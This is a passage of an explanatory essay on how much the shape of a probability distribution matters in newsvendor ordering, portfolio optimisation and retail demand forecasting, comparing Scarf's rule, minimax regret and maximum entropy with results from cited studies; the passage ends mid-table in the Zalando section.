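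This t distribution has infinite variance, although the shop started from a standard deviation of 50. A manager who follows Scarf's rule to avoid committing to a distribution therefore orders exactly as much as someone who believes in a rather extreme one.

Scarf's shop is cautious only about the distribution, and still judges each order by its average profit under the worst one. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (Li, Mao and Valimoradi, 2025) works out orders for shops that dislike bad luck as well. If the coat shop judges each order by the average of the worst half of its results, Scarf's formula still applies, with the critical fractile halved to 0.4, and the order falls to about 90. Under other kinds of risk aversion, a more cautious shop should order more when leftovers cost little.

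### Regret and the value of knowing the distribution

Scarf's rule ignores what the shop gives up if demand is better than the worst case. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested another criterion, minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here the regret of an order is its expected cost minus the expected cost of the best order for the true distribution. Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, describe minimax regret as a way to avoid planning only for the worst case or only for the best.

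Yue, Chen and Wang (2006), in *Expected Value of Distribution Information for the Newsvendor Problem*, show how to find the order with the smallest maximum regret when the shop knows only the mean and standard deviation. They call the regret the expected value of distribution information, because it is the most a shop about to place a given order should pay to learn the true distribution first. Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, extend the approach to shops with other information, for example that the demand distribution is symmetric or has a single peak.

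For the coat shop, the order with the smallest maximum regret is about 129. Its regret reaches that maximum, about $654, under two very different distributions. In the first, demand is 93 in about 98% of seasons and 475 in the rest, so the best order is 93, and each coat beyond that loses about $18 on average. In the second, demand is 56 or 157 with nearly equal chances, and the best order is 157.

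| Order | Expected cost if demand is normal | Highest possible expected cost | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 (minimax regret) | $1,450 | $2,019 | $654 |
| 137.5 (Scarf) | $1,406 | $2,000 | $809 |
| 142 (normal) | $1,400 | $2,005 | $895 |

Scarf's rule minimizes the highest possible expected cost, but the three orders differ by less than 1% on that measure and by far more in regret. In the table, learning the true distribution is worth $6 to a shop that follows Scarf's rule if demand is normal, and $809 in the worst case. A shop that doesn't know the shape can't tell which figure is closer to its own, which makes the concept of distribution information less helpful than it sounds.

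Regret can also be measured as the ratio of a decision's cost to the lowest possible cost. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, argue that a $100 regret that adds 50% to the lowest possible cost is worse than a $200 regret that adds 10%. In one example, with a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 122, the minimax regret order is 918 units, which could cost 2.03 times the minimum. An order of 911 never costs more than 1.645 times the minimum, but its largest regret is $516 instead of $460. Someone who doesn't choose a distribution still has to choose a criterion, and the data don't determine that choice either.

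### Probabilities that describe a model

A forecaster with a detailed computer model has a different problem, because the model can produce a complete distribution that may not apply to the real world. Meteorologists, for example, run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 30 runs out of 100 produce a storm, they might announce a 30% chance of a storm. Thompson and Smith (2019) argue in *Escape from model-land* that 30% is the chance of a storm in "model-land", a world that works exactly as the model does. Anyone who treats it as the chance of a real storm implicitly assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

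In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting conditions can grow into a large error in the forecast. Running the model from many starting points accounts for this, but it cannot correct a small error in the equations, which also grows. The resulting distribution becomes more misleading over time, and may be too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place.

A model also gives no probability to anything it cannot simulate. Many economists and central banks used models with no financial sector, and Thompson and Smith think this omission may well have ruled out a banking collapse like that of 2007–08. They call such events "Big Surprises" and say these happen disturbingly often in meteorology, geology and economics.

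The strength of this objection depends on whether anyone can check the forecasts. Forecasters of daily weather or the closing price of oil can compare hundreds or thousands of forecasts with outcomes and find out where their probabilities are wrong. For such tasks the objection amounts to a demand for calibration, which supporters of whole distributions also make. The objection is much stronger for the temperature in 2100 or the effect of a country leaving the euro, because the event will happen at most once, long after the model is obsolete.

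Even then, Thompson and Smith don't recommend giving up on probabilities. They approve of how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handled its 2013 projections of global temperature. The panel's experts took the range that contained 90% of the climate models' results for 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. That moved more than 20 percentage points of probability outside the models' range. But that judgment doesn't show how the remaining third is split between temperatures above and below the range, or how far outside it they might lie, and someone designing a sea wall needs to know both.

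The objection applies equally to the mean and variance of a model's simulations. A forecaster who reports only those two numbers leaves out details that might have made users suspicious of the model.

### Errors that do not average out

Mean and variance also become unreliable when errors have very heavy tails. Roger Cooke, who has collected expert forecasts for decades, illustrates this with random numbers between 0 and 1. Their running average soon settles near 0.5. Replacing each number with its inverse, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000, produces a distribution with no finite mean. Its running average never settles, because occasional enormous values keep pulling it upward.

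Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, finds the same pattern in real forecasts. He used 10,189 forecasts from 698 experts on 40 panels, who had estimated quantities from their own fields whose true values later became known. He measured each error as a fraction of the true value, and the running average of these errors kept jumping instead of converging. Averaging the experts' estimates before measuring the error hardly helped, and larger panels tended to have slightly larger errors. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine experts' point estimates at all.

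If past errors have no stable average, they have no stable variance either, so a forecaster who reports a mean and the standard deviation of past errors may be reporting figures that depend on chance features of the sample. Scarf's rule has the same problem because it treats the mean and standard deviation as known. In the earlier example, a shop's demand is 93 coats in 98.25% of seasons and 475 in the rest. After 20 seasons, there is a 70% chance that the shop has sold exactly 93 coats every time, in which case it would estimate a standard deviation of zero.

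One remedy is to replace the variance with a more stable measure. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) gives worst-case orders based on the mean and the average of a lower power of demand, such as 1.5, which can be finite when the variance is not. But this still needs a finite mean, and Cooke argues that even the mean may be infinite.

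Cooke himself concludes in favour of whole distributions. His experts gave the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles for each quantity. In an earlier comparison of 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their distributions and taking the median of the result reduced the mean error to 3.8 times, and giving more weight to experts with better records reduced it to 2.2.

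The gap is huge, but part of it probably has little to do with distributions. If nine experts estimate 1 and a tenth estimates 1,000, the average is about 101, while the median is 1. Taking a median of some kind would have removed many of the worst errors. Dividing by the true value also makes errors very large when that value is close to zero, although Cooke found that the running averages of the combined forecasts kept growing even after he excluded true values below 0.1.

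### Sets of probabilities

Someone who can't defend a single distribution can work with the set of all distributions that the evidence allows, which operations researchers call an ambiguity set. Scarf's rule uses such a set, and so did the table of limits for the levee. Das and colleagues list several ways to define one, including by known averages, by features such as a single peak, or by a maximum distance from a distribution that fits past data.

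Sometimes a set of distributions is enough to decide. When protection cost the levee town 15% of the damage it avoided, no distribution in the set could justify protecting. If protection costs 2%, some distributions justify it and others don't. The town then needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case or minimising the largest regret, or it can treat the disagreement as a reason to learn more about the river before deciding.

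A set of distributions seems to be the most honest way to present the climate panel's judgement. If all we know is that the temperature has a two-thirds chance of falling inside the models' range, its chance of ending above that range could be anything from zero to a third. A single distribution would hide that uncertainty. But a wide set leaves many decisions unsettled or leads to very cautious ones, and narrowing it requires the knowledge of shape that sceptics say we lack.

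### How likely is the worst case?

Andersson and colleagues ask what happens if the worst cases are very unlikely. A retailer in California who planned for a massive slide in the San Andreas Fault would order nothing, yet most retailers accept that risk and stay in business. They want protection against rare events but not against extremely rare ones.

The reply requires a probability for each possible demand distribution, and the researchers concede that any such probability is subjective. Someone who has those probabilities doesn't need a robust rule. Suppose a shop thinks that demand is equally likely to follow a normal distribution or one with two peaks, at about 77 and 123, and that both distributions have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. At a critical fractile of 0.8, the best order is 121 for the first and about 125 for the second. Averaging the two distributions gives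 a third, and its 0.8 quantile, about 124, is the order with the highest expected profit, while Scarf's rule gives about 119.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether a decision maker can reasonably weigh one possible shape against another. Anyone who can already has a predictive distribution, however rough, while anyone who can't also has no basis for dismissing Scarf's worst case as unlikely. A strict sceptic has to say that we can't weigh the shapes even for the San Andreas Fault, which is hard to believe because we know a good deal about how often earthquakes of that size happen.

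### From partial knowledge to a distribution

A shop can also know part of the shape. A coat seller may have no idea how likely demand is to exceed 300 and still be confident that its distribution has one peak. *The price of information* (2006), which studies orders that minimise the largest regret, reports that knowing that demand has a regular shape is generally worth more than knowing its mean and variance. This counts against both the strict sceptic and anyone who would reduce a forecast to its mean and variance. The knowledge has to be sound, though. If the town behind the levee had confidently assumed a single peak, it would have ruled out the ice jam.

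The maximum entropy method turns such partial knowledge into one distribution by picking the one with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of −p ln p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33. The physicist Edwin Jaynes defended this choice by arguing that it adds the least information to what the forecaster already knows.

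The calculation is a constrained maximisation. If the forecaster knows the mean and variance, setting the derivatives to zero shows that each probability must have the form

p(x) = exp(a + bx + cx²)

The forecaster then chooses a, b and c so that the probabilities add up to 1 and have the right mean and variance. If any value is possible, this gives the normal distribution. If demand cannot be negative, it usually gives a normal curve cut off at zero and rescaled. Andersson and colleagues give an example with ten sales figures that have a mean of 75.4 and a standard deviation of 44.1. Before the cut, the fitted normal curve is centred near 64 and has a standard deviation of about 53. At a critical fractile of 0.4, the best order under the cut-off distribution is about 60.

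The maximum-entropy distribution depends on which facts the shop knows. If it knows only the lowest and highest possible values, the distribution gives equal probability to everything between them. If it knows only that demand is non-negative and has a certain mean, the distribution is exponential. Each further fact adds a term to the exponent. Such extra facts are easy to include in maximum entropy, but they make worst-case and minimax regret problems very hard to solve. Perakis and Roels find that maximum-entropy distributions also do well on regret, and in simulations by Andersson and colleagues, using them usually lost less money than using Scarf's rule or minimax regret.

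The method is weakest in the tails. The distribution that adds the least information can still understate the risk. For the levee town, it is again the normal curve, which gives a 0.13% chance of the water reaching the top. A forecaster who knows about the ice jam can add its 10% chance as another fact, which will change the distribution, but one who has never heard of it will get 0.13% and won't be able to tell from the calculation that anything is missing.

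## How much the shape changes the result

A shop that knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand can assume a distribution close to a normal curve, as the maximum-entropy method recommends. The assumption may be wrong, but that matters only if knowing the true shape would noticeably improve the result. We can measure the loss by giving the shop the correct mean and standard deviation and calculating its regret.

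### Two peaks instead of one

Andersson and colleagues compare a normal and a two-peaked demand distribution, both with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. The two-peaked one is an equal mix of two normal curves, centred at 77.1 and 122.9, each with a standard deviation of 10. A shop beside a stadium might face demand like this if it has to order before it knows whether there will be a match.

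Suppose a missed sale costs $6 and a leftover costs $4, so the critical fractile is 0.6. The best order is 106.3 units if demand is normal and 114.5 if it has two peaks. Ordering 106.3 units when demand has two peaks raises the expected mismatch cost (leftovers plus missed sales) from $105.65 to $109.26, an increase of 3.4%. If the $6 is the profit on a unit, the shop loses 0.7% of its expected profit.

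The mistake costs little because demand seldom falls between the two peaks. As the order rises from 106.3 to 114.5, the probability that demand is at or below it rises only from 0.52 to 0.6, the probability at the best order. The best order is therefore well above 106.3, but each extra unit adds little to expected profit, from about 77 cents for the first to nothing for the last.

The opposite mistake costs more. If the shop orders 114.5 because it believes demand has two peaks, but demand is actually normal, its mismatch cost is 5.1% above the minimum. Normal demand often falls between 106 and 115, so the extra units are more likely to be left over.

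Khanra and Soman (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*, calculate how much a wrong order adds to the mismatch cost. For normal demand with a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean, and fractiles from 0.25 to 0.75, an order 5% away from the best one adds 1.3% to 2.9%. An order 20% away adds 19% to 50%, because the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the error. They conclude that the newsvendor problem is much more sensitive to order errors than the standard model for restocking a product with steady demand, in which a 20% error adds at most 2.5%.

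The next table repeats the two-peak example at other critical fractiles, with the shortage and leftover costs always totaling $10. The last two columns show how much worse the shop does by assuming a normal curve when demand has two peaks.

| Critical fractile | Best order if normal | Best order if two peaks | Increase in mismatch cost | Expected profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 58.9 | 64.3 | 5.0% | 3.4% |
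| 0.2 | 79.0 | 74.6 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 106.3 | 114.5 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 132.0 | 131.3 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 158.2 | 143.4 | 23% | 0.1% |

The two measures of damage can differ greatly. At a fractile of 0.99, assuming a normal curve raises the mismatch cost by 23%, but a leftover costs only 10 cents, so the shop loses about $1 of a profit of nearly $1,000. At a fractile of 0.05, the loss is also about $1, but the expected profit is only $30. The shape of demand therefore matters more to a shop with thin margins, even if the error in its order is no larger.

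At 0.9 the two best orders are nearly the same, because the two distributions happen to have almost the same 0.9 quantile. The shop would still overestimate its mismatch cost at $43.87, about 19% above the true figure, and might drop a product worth selling.

### A hundred thousand demand distributions

An author can pick an example that makes shape look important or trivial, so Andersson and colleagues generated demand distributions at random, 100,000 for each of three critical fractiles. Each distribution had ten demand levels drawn between 0 and 300, with random probabilities. For each one, they found the best order quantity and its expected profit.

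Next they calculated the orders that Scarf's rule, the minimax regret rule and the maximum-entropy rule would give using only the mean and standard deviation of each distribution. The table gives the average profit that each rule lost compared with the best order, in units where selling an item brings in 1 more than salvaging it.

| Critical fractile | Average profit with the best order | Lost by Scarf's rule | Lost by minimax regret | Lost by maximum entropy |
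|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66.17 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 28.23 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 6.13 | 2.55 | 1.90 | 0.51 |

At a fractile of 0.8, a shop that ignores the shape of the distribution and uses maximum entropy loses 0.7% of its profit. At 0.2, it loses about the same amount of money, but that is 8% of its profit. A shop that uses Scarf's rule loses 42% at 0.2.

Most of that 42% comes from the choice of rule rather than from missing information. If the shop switched from Scarf's rule to maximum entropy, it would recover 2.04 of the 2.55 without learning anything new about demand. Learning the whole distribution would recover the other 0.51. Scarf's rule does badly at low fractiles because it often orders nothing. When Andersson and colleagues kept only distributions with a standard deviation of at least half the mean, the average profit available at a fractile of 0.2 was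 5.54. Scarf's rule lost all of it, while maximum entropy lost 0.73, or 13%.

Some losses were much larger than the averages. In the worst 1% of cases at a fractile of 0.2, maximum entropy lost at least 2.19, more than a third of the average profit. In the worst 1% at 0.8, it lost at least 2.03, or 3% of the average profit.

How the researchers generated the distributions limits what we can conclude from the comparison. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that distributions with ten scattered demand levels hardly ever resemble the two-value distributions that Scarf's rule guards against. The test therefore favours maximum entropy. Demand also never exceeds 300, so the distributions have no long tails, and the researchers consider the test unsuitable for very high or very low fractiles.

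But demand limited to ten irregular values is probably lumpier than most shops face, which exaggerates the importance of shape. In a second test, Andersson and colleagues mixed two normal curves, centred at 70 and 140, in random proportions. For fractiles between 0.2 and 0.3, maximum entropy lost only about 0.5% of profit, and Scarf's rule about 1.5%.

In both tests the rules used the correct mean and standard deviation, which a real shop has to estimate. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which the shop saw only ten past sales. Demand lay between 0 and 200, with low values more likely than high ones, and the critical fractile was 0.4. Over 1,000 repetitions, the shop earned an average of 76.61 with maximum entropy and 53.18 with Scarf's rule.

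A shop that knew this distribution exactly would order 45.1 units and earn 86.34. A shop that knew only the distribution's true mean and standard deviation, and used maximum entropy, would order 46.4 units and earn within 0.1% of that amount. The 11% shortfall in the experiment therefore came almost entirely from errors in estimating the mean and standard deviation. In this case, a few more months of sales data would have helped far more than a perfect description of the shape.

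### Investors with a threshold

Levy and Markowitz found that mean–variance portfolios come close to the best ones for investors with smooth utility functions. The harder test is an investor whose preferences change abruptly at some level of return, such as a fund whose lender can demand its money back after a 5% loss.

Such an investor can use full-scale optimisation, which takes a record of past returns and calculates the utility that a mix of assets would have given the investor in each month, then averages over the months. A computer searches for the mix with the highest average. The method uses every feature of the record, including lopsidedness and extreme months, and works with any utility function.

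*Mean–variance versus full-scale optimisation* (Adler and Kritzman, 2007) compares the two methods on monthly hedge fund returns from 1994 to 2003. Some of its investors have a "kinked" utility function, which is logarithmic down to a threshold return of −1% or −5% and falls about ten times as steeply below it. Others have an S-shaped function based on work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain but accept it when they stand to lose. With the paper's settings for the S-shaped function, a gain of 10% is worth only 26% more than a gain of 1%, so investors with this function care mostly about how often they finish above their threshold.

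The researchers split the record into two five-year halves. In one half they found the full-scale portfolio and the mean–variance portfolio with the same expected return. They tested both on 1,000 artificial five-year histories, each made by drawing 60 months at random from the other half, with repeats allowed. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Because the kinked function is logarithmic above its threshold, we can convert its average utilities into guaranteed monthly returns. The table shows the full-scale portfolio's advantage in percentage points a month.

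| Threshold | Years used to choose the portfolio | Advantage in those years | Advantage in the other half | Histories in which full-scale did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1994–1998 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 61% |
| −1% | 1999–2003 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 67% |
| −5% | 1994–1998 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 56% |
| −5% | 1999–2003 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 85% |

In the years used to choose the portfolios, the full-scale portfolio's advantage is between 3 and 7 percentage points a year, which is very large. In the other half of the years, the advantage falls by more than four-fifths in three of the four cases, to about half a point a year, and is about 3 points a year in the fourth. For investors with S-shaped preferences, the full-scale portfolio did better in 78% to 98% of the histories.

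These percentages overstate how sure we can be. All 1,000 histories in a test reshuffle the same 60 months, so the 98% is not the chance that full-scale optimisation will do better over a new five-year period. In effect, the study has only two test periods. Adler and Kritzman also explain that the method can do better most of the time but only slightly better on average because the mean–variance portfolio occasionally does much better.

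Adler and Kritzman chose hedge funds because their returns are far from normally distributed, and they warn that the result may not hold for assets whose return distributions have a less persistent shape. They argue that some hedge funds have a lasting reason for a non-normal shape. A merger arbitrage fund, for example, buys shares in companies that have agreed to a takeover. It earns a modest return if the takeover goes through and makes a large loss if it doesn't, so its returns cluster around two levels.

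### The same preferences with ordinary shares

Anderson, Binner and colleagues (2008), in *Mean-Variance vs. Full-Scale Optimization*, ran a similar comparison with assets whose returns are closer to normal. Their investors divided their money among three share indices, one each for large British companies, medium-sized British companies, and emerging markets. The data covered 96 months from 1999 to 2006. For each of 103 utility functions, the researchers checked all 20,301 possible portfolios, varying the share in each index in steps of half a percent.

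For smooth utility functions, the gain from using the whole distribution was almost exactly zero. For kinked functions, it was worth a guaranteed return of 0.02% a year on average in the original data and 0.04% out of sample. For S-shaped functions, it was worth 0.2% a year in both. An investor could save as much by choosing an index fund with slightly lower fees, though the researchers call this "a substantial gain".

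One of their kinked functions has the same −1% threshold and tenfold slope as one of Adler and Kritzman's. An investor with this function gained between 3 and 6 percentage points a year with hedge funds, in the data used to choose the portfolio, and 0.0% with the three share indices. Since the preferences are identical, the difference must come from the assets.

The results for S-shaped functions depended heavily on the investor's threshold. With a threshold of −2.5% a month, the full-scale portfolio did better out of sample for 16 of 17 functions, by as much as 1.8% a year. With a threshold of −5%, it did worse for 13 of 17, by as much as 2% a year. Both sets of results come from the same two four-year periods, in which only a few months had losses of 5% or more, so a portfolio designed around those months is based on very few observations.

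The study also reports gains as a percentage of utility, which can be badly misleading. For one S-shaped function, a 270% gain in utility was equivalent to a guaranteed return of only 1.3% a year, and out of sample the investor lost 0.2% a year. The percentage was so large because the utility of the mean–variance portfolio was close to zero.

*Yau's Affine-Normal Descent for Large-Scale Unrestricted Higher-Moment Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger test, covering 5,440 Chinese stocks. It compares mean–variance portfolios with portfolios that also account for skewness and kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. The researchers chose both kinds using five-minute returns from 2020 to 2023 and held them until June 2025. With the lowest of three return targets, the portfolio that used the extra moments earned 41.7% a year, compared with 36.2% for the mean–variance portfolio.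 With the highest target, the difference shrank to 2 percentage points.

These differences are weak evidence that the extra moments help. At the lowest target, both portfolios were about as concentrated as one split equally between two stocks, so one company's luck could explain the gap. The portfolio that used the extra moments also did worse than the other on the worst tenth of market days, when modeling the tails better might have helped most. When the researchers repeated the test on other periods, the two portfolios were almost indistinguishable at the two lower targets in 2024 and in the first half of 2025.

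### What estimating the shape costs

Lassance found that errors in estimating higher moments can cancel the gain from using them. To isolate those errors, he simulated returns from a distribution that never changes. He compared two portfolios chosen to limit losses on the worst 1% of days, as estimated from the first four moments. One was unrestricted, and the other had to lie on the mean–variance frontier. He tried 10, 30 and 50 assets and one to ten years of daily data.

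In the data used to choose the portfolios, the unrestricted portfolio always did better. In new data, it did better in only one of the 15 combinations, the one with 10 assets and ten years of data. Both sets of data came from the same distribution, so estimation error alone reversed the ranking. Real markets also change over time, which makes old data less useful.

Lassance then tested three measures of risk on two sets of 25 US share portfolios from 1970 to 2020. After trading costs, the frontier portfolios beat the unrestricted portfolios in four of the six comparisons, even though each comparison used the measure that the unrestricted portfolio was meant to optimise. A fifth comparison was practically a tie.

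Choosing the point on the frontier by its effect on higher moments also usually worked better than taking the portfolio with the smallest variance. Lassance's method summarizes shape in one estimate instead of thousands.

Ruelloux, Bongiorno and Challet (2026), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage for Higher Moments Estimation in Large Portfolios*, show how severe the estimation problem is for fourth moments, which describe how large movements in several stocks coincide. Fifty stocks have 292,825 distinct fourth moments. The researchers estimated them from 100 days of US returns, then compared the estimates with the values over the next 100 days. The ordinary estimates had an error of 3.05, on a scale where forecasting zero for every fourth moment gives an error of exactly 1.

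More data made the ordinary estimates worse. With 500 days, their error rose to 8.16, because a longer period is more likely to include a crash such as that of March 2020, and a few extreme days can dominate a fourth moment. The researchers' method takes the main patterns of joint movement from recent data but sets their strength using averages from thousands of earlier periods. Its error was 0.78 with 100 days and 0.72 with 500. For the kurtosis of random portfolios, it reduced the error with 500 days from 2.15 to 0.12.

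This is good evidence that investors can forecast some features of shape if they average over enough history, but weaker evidence that these forecasts change their decisions. The method sets all skewness to zero, and sometimes no single probability distribution could have the variances and fourth moments it uses. When the researchers required these to fit one distribution, penalizing the fourth moment barely changed the portfolio, which stayed close to the lowest-variance one.

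### One takeover or twenty-five

Diversification explains much of the difference between hedge funds and share indices. Suppose a takeover bet earns 3% with probability 0.9 and loses 20% with probability 0.1. Its mean return is 0.7% and its standard deviation is 6.9%. A fund holding only this bet has a 10% chance of losing more than 1%, but a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 40% chance.

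If the fund spreads its money equally over 25 independent bets of this kind, the standard deviation falls to 1.38%. The true chance of losing more than 1% is then 9.8%, and the normal curve gives 10.9%, so the mean and standard deviation are nearly enough for a fund whose lender would step in after a 1% loss.

The mean and variance are not enough if the lender would step in only after a 5% loss. Nine of the 25 takeovers would have to fail, and the chance of that is about one in 2,200, while the normal curve gives one in 55,000. As a portfolio is diversified, the middle of its distribution comes to look normal long before the tails do. Real takeovers are also more likely than independent bets to fail together, for example when credit dries up, and this makes the tail heavier.

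An unusual distribution or an unusual preference alone seldom makes the shape important. Adler and Kritzman left smooth utility functions out of their hedge fund test because using mean and variance caused negligible error for those functions, and a sharp threshold made no difference to the investor in three broad share indices. The shape matters most when both are present, as when a company's survival depends on one lawsuit or a fund holds a few takeover bets under a strict loan agreement. A shop is in a similar position when it earns a thin margin on a product with two very different possible levels of demand, but it gains from using the shape only if it has enough sales data to estimate it.

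## Whether the shape can be forecast: evidence from retail demand

A shop has to estimate the shape of its demand distribution from past sales, which contain very little information about rare events. Of 36 past seasons, fewer than two on average will have demand above the 0.95 quantile. If the shop estimates that quantile directly from its records, the estimate depends on a couple of unusual seasons.

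### Estimating a high quantile

The standard error of an estimate is how much it would vary, measured as a standard deviation, if we could collect the data again many times. For a quantile q at level p, estimated directly from n observations, it is roughly

√(p(1 − p)) / (f(q) × √n)

where f(q) is the density at the quantile. The top line reflects how much the share of observations below q varies by chance. Dividing by the density turns an error in that share into an error in units of demand, and because the density is low in the tail, a small error in the share becomes a large error in the quantity. For the 0.95 quantile of a normal distribution, the standard error is about 2.1 standard deviations divided by √n.

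A forecaster who assumes that demand is normal can instead add 1.645 estimated standard deviations to the estimated mean. This uses every observation, not just the highest few, and lowers the standard error to about 1.5σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of demand and 1.5 approximates √(1 + 1.645²/2). The direct method needs nearly twice as much data to be equally precise.

For a shop with 36 past seasons and a standard deviation of 50 coats, the standard error is about 18 coats with the direct method and 13 with the normal assumption. A small error raises the mismatch cost above its minimum by a fraction equal to about half the square of the error, measured in standard deviations. The shop therefore pays on average about 6% more than the minimum with the direct method and 3% more with the normal assumption.

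That comparison favours the normal assumption because demand really is normal. Suppose demand is exponential instead, with many low values and a long upper tail, and has a mean of 100 coats. Its 0.95 quantile is 300, but the normal method gives about 264, roughly 35 coats too low, however much data the shop collects. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of three methods, calculated from large-sample formulas.

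| Method | Typical error with 36 observations | Typical error with 400 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Read the quantile directly from the data | 73 coats | 22 coats |
| Assume a normal distribution (wrong) | 63 coats | 38 coats |
| Assume an exponential distribution (right) | 50 coats | 15 coats |

With fewer than about 75 observations, assuming the wrong shape for the distribution works better than assuming none, because the estimate varies less and this makes up for its bias. With more observations, the direct method, which assumes no shape, works better. Few shops collect 400 observations under the same conditions, since demand changes with the weekday, the price and the season.

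### Where the money comes from

Better forecasts can raise a retailer's profit in three ways, and researchers often report only the total gain. The retailer can begin to account for uncertainty by adding a spread to a single-number forecast. It can replace a normal curve with the true shape of the demand distribution. Or it can forecast the mean more accurately, which leaves less uncertainty.

For the wetsuit seller O'Neill, accounting for the spread of demand added about $14,000 in expected profit. A better forecast of the mean that cut the standard deviation by a fifth would add another $6,600. Using the true shape of the distribution would add about $1,600 if O'Neill's demand resembled the random distributions that Andersson and colleagues generated.

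### Fresh food sold online

Shape should matter more to online grocers, because they aim to run out very rarely. In *Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery*, Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues (2018) studied a German retailer with service targets of 97% to 99%. In the newsvendor problem, a 97% target implies that a missed sale costs about 32 times as much as a leftover. The researchers inferred the cost of a missed sale from the target because nobody could say what a disappointed customer costs in the long run.

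The retailer's data were unusually good because it recorded what customers put in their baskets before telling them whether the items were in stock. Most shops know what they sold but not what they would have sold if they hadn't run out.

An ordinary linear regression predicts the mean from features such as price and last week's demand, and usually assumes normal errors with the same spread every day. Distributional regression also lets the spread, and sometimes the shape, depend on the features, and the forecaster can choose a family of distributions other than the normal. This might help with the retailer's grape sales, which peak on Mondays, when businesses stock up, and vary more when the usual level is higher. The sales are also lopsided, with an upper tail that lengthens as the price rises.

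Ulrich and colleagues tested the methods on tomatoes, carrots, grapes, mushrooms and minced meat from six warehouses. They trained each model on twelve months of data and forecast the next month, then repeated this for a year, moving forward one month at a time. For every product, some version of distributional regression had the lowest cost, up to 25% below that of linear regression.

The 25% is the combined result of several changes. The distributional models allowed curved relationships between the features and the mean, which linear regression does not, and a spread that changed from day to day. The changing spread seems to have been important. The researchers also tried random forests with a constant spread. These can learn curved relationships too, but they had much higher costs whether combined with a normal, gamma, Poisson or negative binomial distribution.

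The best family of distributions also differed between products. Ulrich and colleagues chose the best family for each product using the same year of results that they used to measure the savings, so a retailer that had to choose in advance would probably have saved less. A poor choice could be expensive. The Poisson distribution did badly because its variance always equals its mean, and real demand varied much more than that.

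Methods that forecast the 0.97 quantile directly did well too. For grapes, they came closest to the target service level, and one of them was the only method to exceed it. But a year has about 300 delivery days, and demand should exceed the 0.97 quantile on only about nine of them. The researchers warn that direct methods can occasionally be far off at extreme quantiles, especially when a few large business orders distort the data.

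### When the distribution is known

A simulation can remove the estimation problem. In *Managing inventories for perishable e-groceries*, Winkelmann, Ulrich and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 days for a product that can stay on sale for several days. The uncertainties were demand, how long each unit lasted, and whether the supplier delivered the full order. On a typical day demand had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A lost sale cost 5, a spoiled unit 1, and each unit held overnight 0.1. Orders took three days to arrive.

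| Ordering rule | Demand met | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor order from the true demand distribution, ignoring unsold stock | 99.7% | 38.84 |
| Averages for all three uncertain quantities | 93.5% | 35.55 |
| Distribution for deliveries, averages for the rest | 92.9% | 38.08 |
| Distribution for demand, averages for the rest | 98.5% | 17.20 |
| Distributions for all three | 98.5% | 17.07 |

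Using the demand distribution instead of average demand reduced costs by 51.6%. This gain comes from adding a spread, and it looks large because the baseline retailer orders only enough to meet average demand and keeps no safety stock. A retailer whose lost sales cost five times as much as spoiled units is unlikely to order this way. When the researchers lowered the cost of a lost sale to 0.5, using distributions for all three quantities saved only 2.6%.

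The shape of the demand distribution contributed very little here. For a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the newsvendor order is about 119 with both the study's negative binomial distribution and a normal distribution. Even the 0.97 quantiles differ by only about 3 units, at 141 for the negative binomial and 138 for the normal.

The table also shows that more information does not automatically lead to better decisions. The newsvendor rule used the correct demand distribution but did worse than the rule based on averages, because it ordered every day as if the shelves were empty. Knowing the distribution of deliveries also raised costs by 7.1% when the retailer used averages for everything else. The rule based on averages added 1.6% to every order to cover the average shortfall in deliveries. Because most deliveries were complete, this usually left some extra stock, which happened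 to protect against high demand. Using the distribution of deliveries removed this protection.

### Zalando's comparison

A much larger test comes from Zalando, an online fashion retailer that also stores and ships goods for other merchants. *A practical approach to replenishment optimization* (Presbitero, Syrén and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that recommends when these merchants should restock and how much they should order. It forecasts 39 quantiles of weekly demand for each product, from 0.025 to 0.975, and simulates twelve weeks of sales, returns and deliveries 500 times for each ordering plan it considers. It then picks the plan with the lowest 75th percentile of cost, the level that costs stay below in three out of four simulations.

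The researchers compared the system with the orders that about 800 merchants had placed for some 2 million articles between October 2023 and September 2024. They started a simulation in each of the twelve months and measured the results over six weeks. They also tested versions of the system with some parts removed. The gains below are relative to the merchants' own orders.

| Demand forecast | Cost that the system minimises | Gain in sales value | Gain after fulfilment costs | Demand met |
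|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | 75th percentile | 22.11% | 21.95% | 91.1% |
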